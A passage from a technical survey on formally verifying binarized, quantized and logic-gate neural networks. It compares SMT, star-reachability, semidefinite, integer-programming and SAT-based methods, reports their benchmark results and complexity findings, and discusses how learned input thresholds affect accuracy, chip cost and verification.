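*An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extends the verifier Marabou and makes as few yes/no choices as it can. An SMT solver combines the case-by-case search of a SAT solver with a method for another kind of constraint, here linear inequalities over real numbers. The extended verifier finds values that satisfy the linear inequalities, looks for neurons whose output does not match the sign of their sum, and corrects the values. If the corrections fail, it splits a neuron into two cases: s ≥ 0 with output +1, and s ≤ −m with output −1, where s is the neuron's sum and m is a small margin.

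Because Marabou already handled other kinds of layer, the extended version also accepts networks that are only partly binarised. On one such network, which classifies images of clothing with 71 per cent accuracy, the extended Marabou solved 203 of 300 robustness problems within two hours each. Proving robustness took 9 seconds on average, and finding a counterexample took 22 minutes on average.

Marabou can split a hard problem in two either by halving the range of an input or by fixing the sign of a neuron's weighted sum. When fixing signs, it favours neurons whose sums can extend about equally far on both sides of zero, which makes the two subproblems similarly difficult. Amir and colleagues compared both strategies on 500 robustness problems for an MNIST network. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, fixing signs solved 458 and halving input ranges solved 218. The network has 784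 inputs, so halving the range of one pixel narrows the problem only slightly, whereas fixing a neuron in an early layer restricts the later layers.

Star reachability works forwards from the input region instead of searching for a single input. A star is a set of points described by a centre, several directions and linear limits on how far to go in each direction. Ivashchenko, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Binary Neural Networks on Continuous Input Space using Star Reachability*, pass a star through the network layer by layer. When a neuron's sum can have either sign, the exact version cuts the star in two and continues with both, so a layer of n neurons can produce 2ⁿ stars. The approximate version keeps one star and lets the neuron's output be any number from −1 to 1, regardless of its sum. If the resulting set contains no wrong output, the network is safe. Otherwise, the program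 tries 50 random inputs and answers "unknown" if none of them fails.

The exact version never ran into exponential growth on fully connected MNIST networks. It solved every problem for a network of 1,220 neurons in about 3 to 5 seconds, while Marabou solved none within 5,000 seconds. The convolutional networks from EEV were much harder to verify. The exact version ran out of time and memory, and the approximate one decided only 10 to 15 per cent of the MNIST problems and 57 to 66 per cent of the colour photograph problems. EEV decided all of them and was usually several times faster, but its proofs cover networks that round their inputs.

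The perturbation bounds in the fully connected tests run from 0.1 to 15 and probably refer to a brightness scale from 0 to 255, although Amir and colleagues describe brightness as running from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, a bound of 1 would let any image turn into any other, so no image could be robust, yet both tools prove images robust at that bound. On a scale from 0 to 255, even 15 is a faint change, so few neurons would change sign. That would help explain why the exact stars rarely split.

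The two tools also gave conflicting results. In the comparison by Ivashchenko and colleagues, Marabou reported 186 violations for the smallest network and the exact star method reported 79, so they disagree on at least 107 answers. In the one case the researchers examined closely, Marabou gave no counterexample, and they could not find the cause. Running the network on a concrete counterexample would show whether a reported violation is real.

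### Loose relaxations and how to tighten them

A relaxation saves time only if it excludes enough impossible solutions. In the example with s between −0.1 and 0.5, take an input with s = 0.1. The true output is +1, but if β may be a fraction, the conditions allow any output from −0.6 to 1. For general limits, they allow every z between −1 and 1 for which

2s/u − 1 ≤ z ≤ 1 − 2s/l.

This region is a trapezoid on a graph of z against s. Amir and colleagues use the same trapezoid to calculate limits for later layers. The slack accumulates over several layers, so the relaxation may contain a wrong answer that no real input produces.

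Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, use products of variables to get a tighter relaxation. They describe a sign neuron with input s and output z by z² = 1 and zs ≥ 0. They then replace the products with new variables and require a matrix of these variables to have no negative eigenvalue (a semidefinite constraint). This gives a lower bound on the correct class's lead over another class. If the bound is positive for every other class, the image is robust. Otherwise the method gives no answer, so it can prove robustness but cannot find an attack.

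In its basic form, this relaxation can be worse than the trapezoid. The remedy is to add conditions that are always true but that the relaxation would otherwise lose. For a neuron with n inputs of ±1 and threshold 0, two true statements are

(z + 1)(n − s) ≥ 0 and (z − 1)s ≥ 0.

Adding them cancels the product zs and leaves z ≥ 2s/n − 1, one edge of the trapezoid. With all the extra conditions, the relaxation is provably at least as tight as the linear one.

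The tests used real-valued pixels and two MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 500 neurons. The next table shows how many of 100 images each method proved robust for the sparser network, with bounds converted to a 0–255 scale. The exact solver had at most 600 seconds per image.

| Bound | Linear relaxation | Semidefinite relaxation | Average time | Exact solver | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
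| 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 3.6 s | 95 | 0.04 s |
| 0.5 | 31 | 60 | 6.7 s | 94 | 1.2 s |
| 1 | 1 | 21 | 10.8 s | 50 | 252 s |
| 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 38 s | 12 | 428 s |

The semidefinite relaxation is clearly better than the linear one, but the exact solver proves more images robust at every bound. Yang and colleagues report that their method is 4.5 times faster than the exact solver on average. On the images their method proved robust, however, the exact solver was faster up to a bound of 1 (1.4 against 8.2 seconds) and slower only at 1.5 (192 against 27 seconds). Their method does better when the bound limits the Euclidean distance between two images. At the largest such bounds, it proved more images robust than the exact solver could within its time limit (13 against 6 for the sparser network and 27 against 23 for the other). Over all the Euclidean bounds tested, it was 11.4 times faster on average.

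These bounds are tiny. A pixel in an ordinary 8-bit image cannot change by less than one grey level, so a proof for a bound of 0.5 matters only if the network receives values between the usual levels, for example after rescaling.

### Integer programming in 2025

*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) gives each pixel an integer variable from 0 to 255 and improves the usual formulation in two ways. For the largest network in the paper, the formulation has 784 pixel variables and 1,100 binary variables, one per hidden neuron.

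First, they let the solver choose the wrong class, whereas earlier programs ran a separate search for each of the nine wrong digits. Second, before the main search, they look for facts about one layer at a time, such as that a neuron is constant throughout the permitted region or that two neurons are never on together. Suppose P is 1 when at least two of A, B and C are true, and Q is 1 when at least two of them are false. P and Q can never both be 1. But the relaxation can set A, B and C to one half, which lets P and Q both reach 0.75. Adding the condition P + Q ≤ 1 excludes this. Finding each such fact requires solving a separate integer program, but a small one that covers only one layer.

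The main tests limited the total change in brightness over all pixels, counting a change from black to white as 1. On 445 problems with a limit of one hour each, the additional facts had a large effect:

| Formulation | Solved | Average time | Average number of cases searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search for all wrong classes | 376 | 211.7 s | 9,228 |
| The same, with constant neurons | 388 | 40.6 s | 78 |
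| The same, with constant neurons and pairs | 431 | 25.5 s | 7 |

The averages are geometric means, which give less weight to the slowest problems. For the largest network, the gap between the relaxation and the best attack found was 180 per cent of the largest lead that the output layer can give a wrong class. The additional facts reduced this gap to 14 per cent, so the relaxation had been the main obstacle.

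Integer programming still works much less well when every pixel can change at once. A total change of 3 can shift a first-layer sum by at most 3, however many pixels feed into the neuron. If each of 784 pixels can change by 0.03, the sum can shift by up to 23.5, which leaves far fewer neurons constant. Kim and Luedtke tested this case on one network with 400 hidden neurons and ten images. The largest bound they could prove averaged 0.032, or about 8 grey levels, compared with 0.026 without the additional facts. Knowing only which neurons were constant did not improve the bound.

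The studies differ in what they allow as input and in whether their answers are exact:

| Method | Inputs tested | Largest BNN tested | Time per problem | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus and Kochenderfer | black-and-white pixels; real aircraft data | size not reported | 0.2 to 6 s | yes, except where a sum is exactly 0 |
| Amir and colleagues | real | 220 neurons | 7 s to 30 min for most proofs | yes, if the margin m is small enough |
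| Ivashchenko and colleagues, exact | real | 1,220 neurons | 3 to 5 s | yes |
| Ivashchenko and colleagues, approximate | real | 1,220 neurons, also convolutional | 0.1 to 10 s | no |
| Yang and colleagues | real | 1,000 hidden neurons | 4 to 139 s | no, proves robustness only |
| Kim and Luedtke | 256 levels | 1,100 hidden neurons | 25.5 s on average | yes |

The times do not rank the methods, because the networks, bounds and computers differ.

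None of these methods produces a structure like a finished decision diagram, which people can use to count misclassified inputs or answer new questions with little computation. Kim and Luedtke, for example, solved up to six separate problems to find the largest safe bound for one image. The exact star method comes closest to a reusable result, because it can return the complete set of counterexamples in the region. But this set is a collection of many-sided shapes in 784 dimensions, and measuring their total volume would itself be hard.

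### Rounding errors at the sign function

Rounding errors are more dangerous for a sign neuron than for most others. Yang and colleagues give the example of a sum that a solver calculates as −1.95 × 10⁻¹⁴. An error of that size could turn the sum positive, which would change the output from −1 to +1. In a network with smooth activations, the same error would change the output by a similarly tiny amount.

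The formulations handle sums close to zero differently. The conditions of Lazarus and Kochenderfer allow both outputs at zero, which can cause false alarms. Marabou excludes sums between −m and 0, so if m is too large, it can miss a real counterexample and report a false proof. Yang and colleagues added a margin of 10⁻⁷ to the exact solver in their comparison. For their own method, they can put guaranteed bounds on the rounding errors.

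Whole-number pixels largely remove the difficulty. If brightness is a multiple of 1/255 and all weights are −1, 0 or +1, every first-layer sum is also a multiple of 1/255. Kim and Luedtke place the boundary halfway between two adjacent sums. This leaves a gap of 1/255 between the sums that turn the neuron on and those that turn it off, which is far larger than a typical rounding error. Their method uses the grid of pixel values without creating an indicator for each threshold.

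### Storing each number as bits

Bit-vector encodings lie between indicators and real numbers: they represent each value in ordinary binary, using b Boolean variables for 2ᵇ levels. They suit fixed-point networks, whose weights and activations have a fixed number of bits, such as six or eight, because the formula can reproduce every rounding step of the deployed program exactly.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes a neuron in a quantized network in three steps. The neuron calculates a weighted sum, rounds it down by dropping the lowest bits, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1. A bit-vector SMT solver can translate these steps into a Boolean circuit and pass it to a SAT solver.

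The additions and multiplications make this circuit large. Multiplying two k-bit numbers gives up to 2k bits, and adding n such products safely takes

2k + log₂(n) + 1

bits, rounded up. For 784 inputs of six bits each, the sum needs 23 bits. A BNN neuron only has to count agreements between its inputs and weights, but this neuron needs hundreds of multiplications and a wide adder.

Henzinger and colleagues reduce the formula in three ways. They calculate the range of each sum and remove any part of the clipping that can never apply. They also use the range to represent the sum with fewer bits, so that a sum between −1,000 and 3,000 gets 13 bits instead of 23. Finally, they reuse products, so if the formula already contains 3x, they get 6x by shifting its bits one place.

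The experiments used a 6-bit MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. At ε = 1, the new encoding solved all 99 problems and the older one solved 92. At ε = 4, the new encoding solved 54 of 97 and the older one solved 1. The median time over all solved problems fell from 47 minutes with the older encoding to 5 seconds with the new one.

Simplifying the clipping accounted for most of the gain. Without it, the number of solved problems fell from 318 to 88, while without the shorter numbers it fell only to 315. As in integer programming, knowing in advance how neurons behave helped more than reducing the number of variables. But using fewer bits can also help. In an earlier study that Henzinger and colleagues cite, dropping the lowest bit of every variable halved the running time on average.

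### Does quantisation make verification harder?

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Its hardest problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, such as verifying real-valued networks against linear conditions, so the result seemed to explain why verifiers for quantised networks handled only small networks.

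The theorem assumes that the output requirement is a bit-vector formula, which can apply "and", "or" and "not" to all the bits of a number at once. It also assumes that the number of bits is written in binary, so a short description can specify very long numbers. For example, 31 binary digits are enough to specify a length of 2³⁰ bits, or about a billion.

The proof uses these long numbers to store truth tables. Take the statement "for every x there is a y that differs from x". One part of the network always outputs 01, the two possible values of x. Another part passes on a two-bit input, which gives the value of y for each x. The output condition is

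(x and not y) or (y and not x) = 11,

and the input 10 satisfies it. With k variables that begin "for every", the numbers have 2ᵏ bits, and one condition checks all the combinations at once. Deciding whether such statements are true is PSPACE-complete. A network with 8-bit numbers has no room for such tables.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, separate networks that are already quantised from those that come with exact weights and a separate instruction about precision. Their results show where the difficulty arises:

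| Network | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Precision given separately, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Precision given separately, floating-point with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Precision given separately, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

If a network is already quantised, its weights have the full number of bits, so an input value takes no more bits than a weight. A program can therefore check a proposed counterexample in polynomial time by running the network on it.

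The proof that polynomial memory is enough for fixed-point arithmetic uses a machine that reads the numbers bit by bit and stores only the carries, much like a diagram that tests the lowest bits of all features first. In general floating-point arithmetic, the machine may have to shift one number a long way before adding it to another, and storing the bits in between can take too much memory. The best known upper bound for this case is nondeterministic exponential time.

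Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump to PSPACE to the richer conditions rather than to quantisation. Their table supports a narrower conclusion, because verifying an already quantised network remains NP-complete when only bit-vector conditions are added. The jump also requires the precision to be a separate input. An ordinary robustness check of a BNN with 8-bit pixels involves neither bit-vector conditions nor a separate precision input, and a program can check any proposed attack by running the network. Worst-case complexity therefore gives no reason to prefer any one of thermometer indicators, bits or whole-number pixels over the others.

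### The leading verifiers in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, compares tools on standard networks. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 α,β-CROWN came first, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. NNV, the tool in which Ivashchenko's group implemented its star method, came fifth.

The winner calculates linear bounds on the output of each layer and tightens them as much as possible. If the bounds don't settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and calculates new bounds for each. Graphics processors speed up these calculations. For smaller networks, it also uses mixed-integer programs with bounds from the same procedure.

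A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which favours caution. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. Marabou failed to do this in the disputed BNN case. In earlier years, a counterexample could lie slightly outside the permitted input region, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly.

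The thirteen ranked tools do not include EEV, BDD4BNN or any of the other binary-input verifiers from the earlier sections. The ranking therefore shows which methods lead on standard networks, but not how a network trained on binary inputs and checked with a SAT solver would compare.

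## Logic gate networks and learned thresholds, 2022 to 2026

In a logic gate network, every unit is a Boolean gate with two inputs, such as "and" or "exclusive or". The trained network contains no weights, so a SAT solver can process it almost directly as a circuit. Its inputs have to be binary, so continuous inputs are first converted using thresholds. Since 2024, several research groups have trained these thresholds together with the gates.

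### Choosing gates by training

Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, showed how to train networks of logic gates by gradient descent. Each gate's two inputs are randomly chosen outputs of the previous layer, and these connections stay fixed. Training only determines which of the 16 two-input gates goes in each place.

A choice among gates has no gradient, so training replaces true and false with numbers between 0 and 1. For inputs a and b, "and" becomes ab, "or" becomes a + b − ab, and "exclusive or" becomes a + b − 2ab. Each unit has 16 trainable numbers, which determine a probability for each of the 16 gates, and it outputs the average of the gates' results weighted by those probabilities. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.5, the three gates above give 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5. A unit that assigns 60 per cent to "or", 30 per cent to "and" and 10 per cent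 to "exclusive or" outputs 0.71.

After training, each unit keeps only its most probable gate, here "or". The last layer has a group of gates for each class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the most true outputs. On MNIST, the fixed circuits classified more than a million images per second on one processor core, with over 97.5 per cent accuracy. Fixing the gates changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on MNIST, but the change can be much larger for other networks. A proof remains valid in either case because the verifier works on the fixed circuit.

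A gate takes at most four clauses. For example, "G equals A and B" becomes "not G or A", "not G or B" and "G or not A or not B". Three layers of 300 gates therefore need at most 3,600 clauses, far fewer than the counter for a single large BNN neuron can need. Most of the remaining work comes from the input code and from counting the outputs. Once the solver has set the input bits, the value of every gate follows, so the number of valid input codes limits how many cases the solver may have to consider.

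### Comparing every pair of similar inputs

Kresse and colleagues used a SAT solver to verify global robustness, a stronger property than local robustness. Global robustness covers every pair of similar inputs, including inputs that describe people who appear in no dataset. The formula contains two copies of the network, and the solver searches for a pair of similar inputs that the network puts in different classes.

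Almost every network would fail this test if it applied to all inputs, because the class has to change somewhere between neighbouring levels. Kresse and colleagues therefore require stability only when the network's confidence on the first input is above a set limit. Confidence is the winning class's share of all true outputs, so eight true outputs for "yes" and two for "no" give 80 per cent. They use a binary search to find the lowest limit above which no violating pair exists, to within 0.05. They also check that some input reaches this confidence, since otherwise the guarantee would apply to no inputs.

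Two inputs count as similar if their categorical features are equal and the thermometer codes of each numeric feature differ in at most ε bits. Let v₁ to v_B be the indicators of a feature in the first input, from the lowest threshold up, and w₁ to w_B those in the second. The condition is

(v_j implies w_(j−ε)) and (w_j implies v_(j−ε)) for every j from ε + 1 to B.

For the age thresholds 30, 45 and 60 with ε = 1, this means if one person is at least 60, the other must be at least 45, and if one is at least 45, the other must be at least 30. The pair of codes 110 and 111 passes, but the pair 100 and 111 fails because the second person is at least 60 and the first is under 45.

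Here ε counts buckets (the levels of a feature), not years. People aged 31 and 59 are similar under this condition, although they are 28 years apart, while people aged 29 and 46 are not. The same ε is also a stricter requirement for a network with wide buckets than for one with narrow buckets, so results for different codes are hard to compare.

A verifier could express similarity in years with no more clauses. For a limit of δ years, one person reaching a threshold t would imply that the other has reached the highest threshold not above t − δ. If δ is 20, "at least 60" for one person implies "at least 30" for the other, while "at least 45" implies nothing about the other. These implications allow exactly the pairs of codes that two people within 20 years of each other can have.

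Global fairness uses the same formula, but the two inputs must represent people who differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnicity. Kresse and colleagues set ε to 0 in these tests, so all other features had to be the same.

### Results on five datasets

The networks had three layers with 50 to 300 gates each, and the researchers trained five networks for each size and dataset. The SAT solver was Kissat, with a limit of eight hours per network. The last column refers to the fairness checks.

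| Dataset | Records | Numeric features | Categorical features | Classes | Buckets per numeric feature | Finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 5 | up to 100 gates per layer |
| Adult | 46,033 | 3 | 4 | 2 | up to 20 | all sizes |
| Law School | 21,982 | 4 | 5 | 2 | up to 20, often fewer | all sizes |
| COMPAS | 60,798 | 1 | 7 | 3 | up to 20 | all sizes |
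| Adult, five income brackets | 195,665 | 3 | 4 | 5 | up to 20 | all sizes |

For German Credit, the solver also finished the gender check for one network with 150 gates per layer, but for none of the larger ones. Every query took less than ten seconds for one German Credit network with 50 gates per layer and one COMPAS network with 300. Queries took longer as the confidence limit approached the point where the answer changes, as they had in Cheng and colleagues' tests on BNNs.

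The Adult networks reached about 83 per cent accuracy. Kresse and colleagues report that even their smallest networks roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of the conventional networks in an earlier verification study, except on COMPAS, where this required more than 100 gates per layer. They could not reproduce that study's running times and left out a direct comparison. The experiments therefore show that small logic gate networks are practical to verify, but not that they are faster to verify than conventional networks of equal accuracy.

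In the global robustness tests on the two-class Adult data with ε = 4 or 5, no input reached the confidence that the search returned, so the proofs covered no inputs. The checks with ε = 1 generally took longest, although larger values admit more pairs, perhaps because violating pairs are easier to find when more pairs are allowed.

### Does a finer code slow the solver?

Kresse and colleagues suggest that solving time depends on the size of the input code, particularly the number of numeric features. Although the Law School dataset has four such features, solving was faster than expected, which they attribute to its smaller number of buckets.

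German Credit does not fit this explanation well. It was the only dataset with timeouts, yet its numeric features have at most 20 buckets in total and 5⁴ = 625 combinations of levels, compared with 60 buckets and up to 8,000 combinations for Adult. Its twelve categorical features may be the reason, since even with only two values each they would multiply the number of combinations by 4,096. It also has by far the fewest training examples, which may lead to less regular circuits.

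The code adds too few clauses to matter much. A numeric feature with 20 indicators needs 38 clauses for validity across both inputs and 38 for similarity at ε = 1. If more thresholds slow the solver, it must be because they give it more cases to search. In the fairness tests, the two inputs share all their non-sensitive features, so an extra threshold on such a feature adds only one free choice instead of two.

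The size of the output layer has a clearer effect on solving time. On the Adult dataset, Kresse and colleagues enlarged either the output layer or the other layers, keeping the rest at 150 gates. Enlarging the output layer increased solving time substantially, while enlarging the other layers increased it only a little. The network with the larger output layer was also more accurate, at 83.4 per cent, compared with 82.6 per cent for the largest network with a fixed output layer.

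The way the formula counts outputs probably explains the difference. It sorts each class's outputs for both inputs, and sorts all outputs of the first input together to calculate its confidence. For two classes with 128 outputs each, standard sorting networks would need about 9,700 comparators in total, or 19,400 gates, while two copies of a logic gate network with three layers of 256 gates have 1,536. With more classes, the groups to sort are smaller, which may be one reason why solving was generally faster. Kresse and colleagues attribute the speedup to the coarser confidence values.

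Datasets with different numbers of buckets also differed in other ways, so the effect of the number of buckets on solving time remains unknown. Measuring it would require training networks of the same size on the same data with, say, 5, 10 and 20 buckets, and verifying them for the same real distance between inputs.

The random wiring also limits the effect of a finer code. Fifty gates can read at most 100 different bits, so any indicators beyond that number cannot affect the output. Past that point, adding thresholds changes which indicators the network reads, but not how many it can read.

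### Equal steps and quantiles

Equally spaced thresholds are simplest but can waste indicators on rare values. *Weightless Neural Networks for Efficient Edge Inference* (2022) instead assumes that each input follows a normal distribution and places the thresholds so that every level is equally likely. If ages have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 15, three such thresholds are at about 30, 40 and 50. Equal spacing from 0 to 100 gives 25, 50 and 75, and only about 1 per cent of people would be over 75. Thresholds at the quantiles of the training data also aim for equally likely levels, but without assuming a normal distribution.

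The benefit depends on the data. In *BitLogic*, Bührer, Plesner and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer logic networks and varied one design choice at a time. On MNIST, quantile thresholds improved accuracy by only about half a percentage point over equally spaced ones. In *WARP Logic Neural Networks*, Gerlach, Gerlach and colleagues (2026) found a substantial gain on a physics dataset whose features have very different ranges and distributions.

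### How a gradient moves a threshold

Quantiles depend only on the inputs, not on the classes the network has to tell apart. Training can take the classes into account, but the sudden step at a threshold again makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Yue and Jha (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, replace the step with a smooth S-shaped curve during training:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − b))).

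Here b is the threshold and s is the slope, and training adjusts both. When s is positive, raising b lowers the output for every x, at a rate of s × f(x) × (1 − f(x)). If a lower output would reduce the network's error on an example, training on that example raises b.

The slope s determines which training examples affect the threshold b. Features range from 0 to 1, and s starts at 2. With b = 0.4, the output changes with b at a rate of 0.50 for an input of 0.5 and 0.39 for an input of 0.9, so both inputs can move the threshold. Once s has grown to 20, the rates are 2.1 and 0.0009, and only inputs close to the threshold still have much effect on it. After training, a sharp step at b replaces the curve.

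Yue and Jha take their starting thresholds from a decision tree and use four or six per feature. They also train the connections, alternating between one phase for the gates and thresholds and another for the connections. Some thresholds end up below 0 or above 1, which makes their indicators constant, so the program can remove those indicators and simplify the circuit.

Nothing keeps these thresholds in order, and a negative slope reverses an indicator, so that it is true below the threshold. Yue and Jha also give the intermediate layers their own sets of thresholds on the same features. A verifier therefore has to sort all the thresholds on a feature and correct for reversed indicators before it can write the validity constraint. If it treated each set separately, it might accept a person who is over 60 in one layer and under 45 in another.

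In *End-to-end fully-binarized network design*, Nguyen and Guicquero (2025) guarantee that the thresholds stay in order. Their Generic Learned Thermometer for BNNs trains the gaps between thresholds, which are always positive, and adds them up. Three thresholds divide the range from 0 to 1 into four gaps, so the gaps are scaled to total 1. For example, the values 2, 1, 1 and 4 become gaps of 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.5, which put the thresholds at 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5.

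Nguyen and Guicquero keep the sharp step when computing the network's output and use a substitute only for the gradient. In the gradient, a pixel within 0.01 of the threshold gets a weight of 1, and one 0.25 away gets a weight of 0.2. All pixels of a colour channel share the same thresholds, so a small shift in one affects the whole image. To keep training stable, they make the updates smaller for larger images.

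### What learned thresholds gain

Yue and Jha tested their method on 20 datasets. They also trained networks with thresholds fixed at the decision tree's values. Accuracy, with every class weighted equally, averaged 77.9 per cent with trained thresholds and 77.1 per cent with fixed ones.

Which method did better varied with dataset size. Two datasets had no continuous features. Among the rest, trained thresholds were better on nine of the ten datasets with fewer than 2,000 training examples and tied on the other. On the eight larger datasets, fixed thresholds were better on six and trained ones on only one. The largest gain from training the thresholds, 4.7 percentage points, was on a dataset with 516 training examples and 172 test examples, so individual results are noisy. On the largest dataset, with 15,000 training examples, training the thresholds lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Yue and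 Jha's conclusion that training the thresholds is better therefore holds mainly for small datasets, at least when the fixed thresholds come from a decision tree. Networks with fixed thresholds also tended to need more gates.

Nguyen and Guicquero compared learned thresholds with equally spaced ones. The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of one fully binarised network. STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes, and VWW contains photographs with and without people.

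| Images | 8 equal | 8 learned | 32 equal | 32 learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 77.43 | 78.28 | 78.90 | 79.06 |
| STL-10, gamma correction removed | 74.99 | 77.45 | 77.30 | 78.51 |
| VWW, gamma correction removed | 86.91 | 88.66 | 88.72 | 89.43 |

Gamma correction brightens the dark parts of a photograph, so removing it brings the image closer to what a camera sensor measures. A brightness of 0.5 becomes about 0.22, and only two of the eight equally spaced thresholds lie below that. With gamma correction removed, eight learned thresholds were about as accurate as 32 equally spaced ones. On the ordinary photographs, they roughly matched 16. Standard eight-bit binary code preserves all 256 brightness levels, but its accuracy on ordinary STL-10 was only 75.83 per cent, lower than that of eight equally spaced thresholds.

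Gerlach and colleagues found a similar reduction on Jet Substructure Classification (JSC), a five-class task with 16 features measured from particle collisions. Learned thresholds reached about 70 per cent accuracy with five indicators per feature (80 in total), while quantile thresholds needed about 20 per feature (320 in total). The learned thresholds started at the quantiles. Their advantage was smaller when the wiring from the inputs was fixed.

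The saving may reduce accuracy. In another study, a network of the same type and size reached 74 per cent with 200 thresholds per feature, although differences in training may explain part of the gap. On CIFAR-10, Gerlach and colleagues trained two thresholds shared by all pixels and colours, which improved accuracy but made training slightly less stable. Separate thresholds for each colour or pixel were not worthwhile because they made training too sensitive to its settings.

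Designers sometimes use more thresholds even though training makes a smaller number possible. Yue and Jha's earlier networks use 4 or 6 per feature. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025) uses 6 or 10, because predicting a number requires finer distinctions than choosing a class. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) uses 10 or 14.

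### The cost of encoders on a chip

A chip that receives ordinary numbers must compare them with the thresholds before its logic network can start. Mecik and Kumm (2025), in *Implementation and Analysis of Thermometer Encoding in DWN FPGA Accelerators*, measured how much circuitry this takes. Their networks consist of six-input lookup tables, which generalise two-input gates. *Differentiable Weightless Neural Networks* (2024) introduced these tables in trainable form. Earlier figures for these networks had left out the encoders, the circuits that make the comparisons.

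The task was again JSC, with 200 quantile thresholds per feature. Because the thresholds are unevenly spaced, each needs its own comparator. Mecik and Kumm made the comparators smaller by rounding the thresholds to fewer bits. They then trained the networks for ten more epochs, which allowed coarser rounding at almost the same accuracy. The table gives the number of lookup tables on the chip.

| Tables in the trained layer | Accuracy | Without encoder | With encoder, rounding only | With encoder, further training | Increase after further training |
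|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 20 | 106 | 64 | 3.20 times |
| 50 | 74% | 110 | 345 | 311 | 2.83 times |
| 360 | 75.6% | 720 | 1,994 | 1,697 | 2.36 times |
| 2,400 | 76.3% | 4,972 | 18,330 | 7,011 | 1.41 times |

In small networks the encoder takes up more of the chip than the rest of the circuit. The 16 features have 3,200 thresholds in total, but ten six-input tables can read at most 60 of them. The 44 extra tables in the smallest design could not hold 3,200 comparators, so the design software must have removed those the network does not use. A verifier can also leave out the indicators for unused thresholds.

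These figures measure circuit size, not verification time. A formula that starts from the indicators contains no comparators, so the encoder's size on the chip does not affect it. The formula could instead include the encoder and start from the sensor's binary number. It would then be larger but need no validity constraint, because the comparators produce only valid codes. Mecik and Kumm did not run a verifier, so their experiments do not show which version is faster to solve.

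The encoder can also move off the chip. *nanoML for Human Activity Recognition* (2025) proposes sensors that output thermometer codes directly, and Nguyen and Guicquero describe an analogue converter that compares a pixel's voltage with each learned threshold in turn. A proof about the indicators would then depend on the sensor setting its thresholds accurately.

A SAT solver can also shrink the circuit that follows the encoder. *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks* (2025) uses one after training to find gates that compute the same function, so that all but one can be removed. This removed almost no gates when training had chosen only the first layer's connections. It removed more when training had also chosen later connections, but the final circuits were about the same size. Adding the validity constraint to such a check can reveal further duplicates. On valid codes, for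 example, "at least 30 and at least 45" is the same as "at least 45", so the gate that combines them is unnecessary.

### Thresholds trained for verification

The methods described here train thresholds only to improve accuracy, and no method published up to November 2026 appears to include how hard the network is to verify in the training objective. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) lists extensions of logic gate networks to images, sequences, regression and time series, but none aimed at verification.

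The two goals can conflict. Quantile thresholds lie where inputs are common, so in local robustness checks more inputs fall within the perturbation bound of a threshold, which leaves that threshold's indicator free. With a bound of five years, the thresholds at 30, 40 and 50 leave at least one indicator free for 68 per cent of people in the normal distribution above, compared with 39 per cent for the equally spaced thresholds at 25, 50 and 75.

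Learned thresholds could have the same drawback, but if a quarter as many are enough, fewer are likely to lie close enough to any one input for a perturbation to cross them. For the global properties that Kresse and colleagues check, the solver considers all valid codes, however rare the corresponding inputs are. Using fewer thresholds then reduces the number of cases, wherever the thresholds lie.

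A training objective could penalise each training example that lies within the perturbation bound of a threshold, much as Jia and Rinard penalised large counts in BNNs. If the penalty were smooth, gradients could move thresholds into gaps in the data. The penalty would have to be weak enough not to push useful thresholds outside the data's range, where they would add no work for the verifier but would also provide no information to the network.
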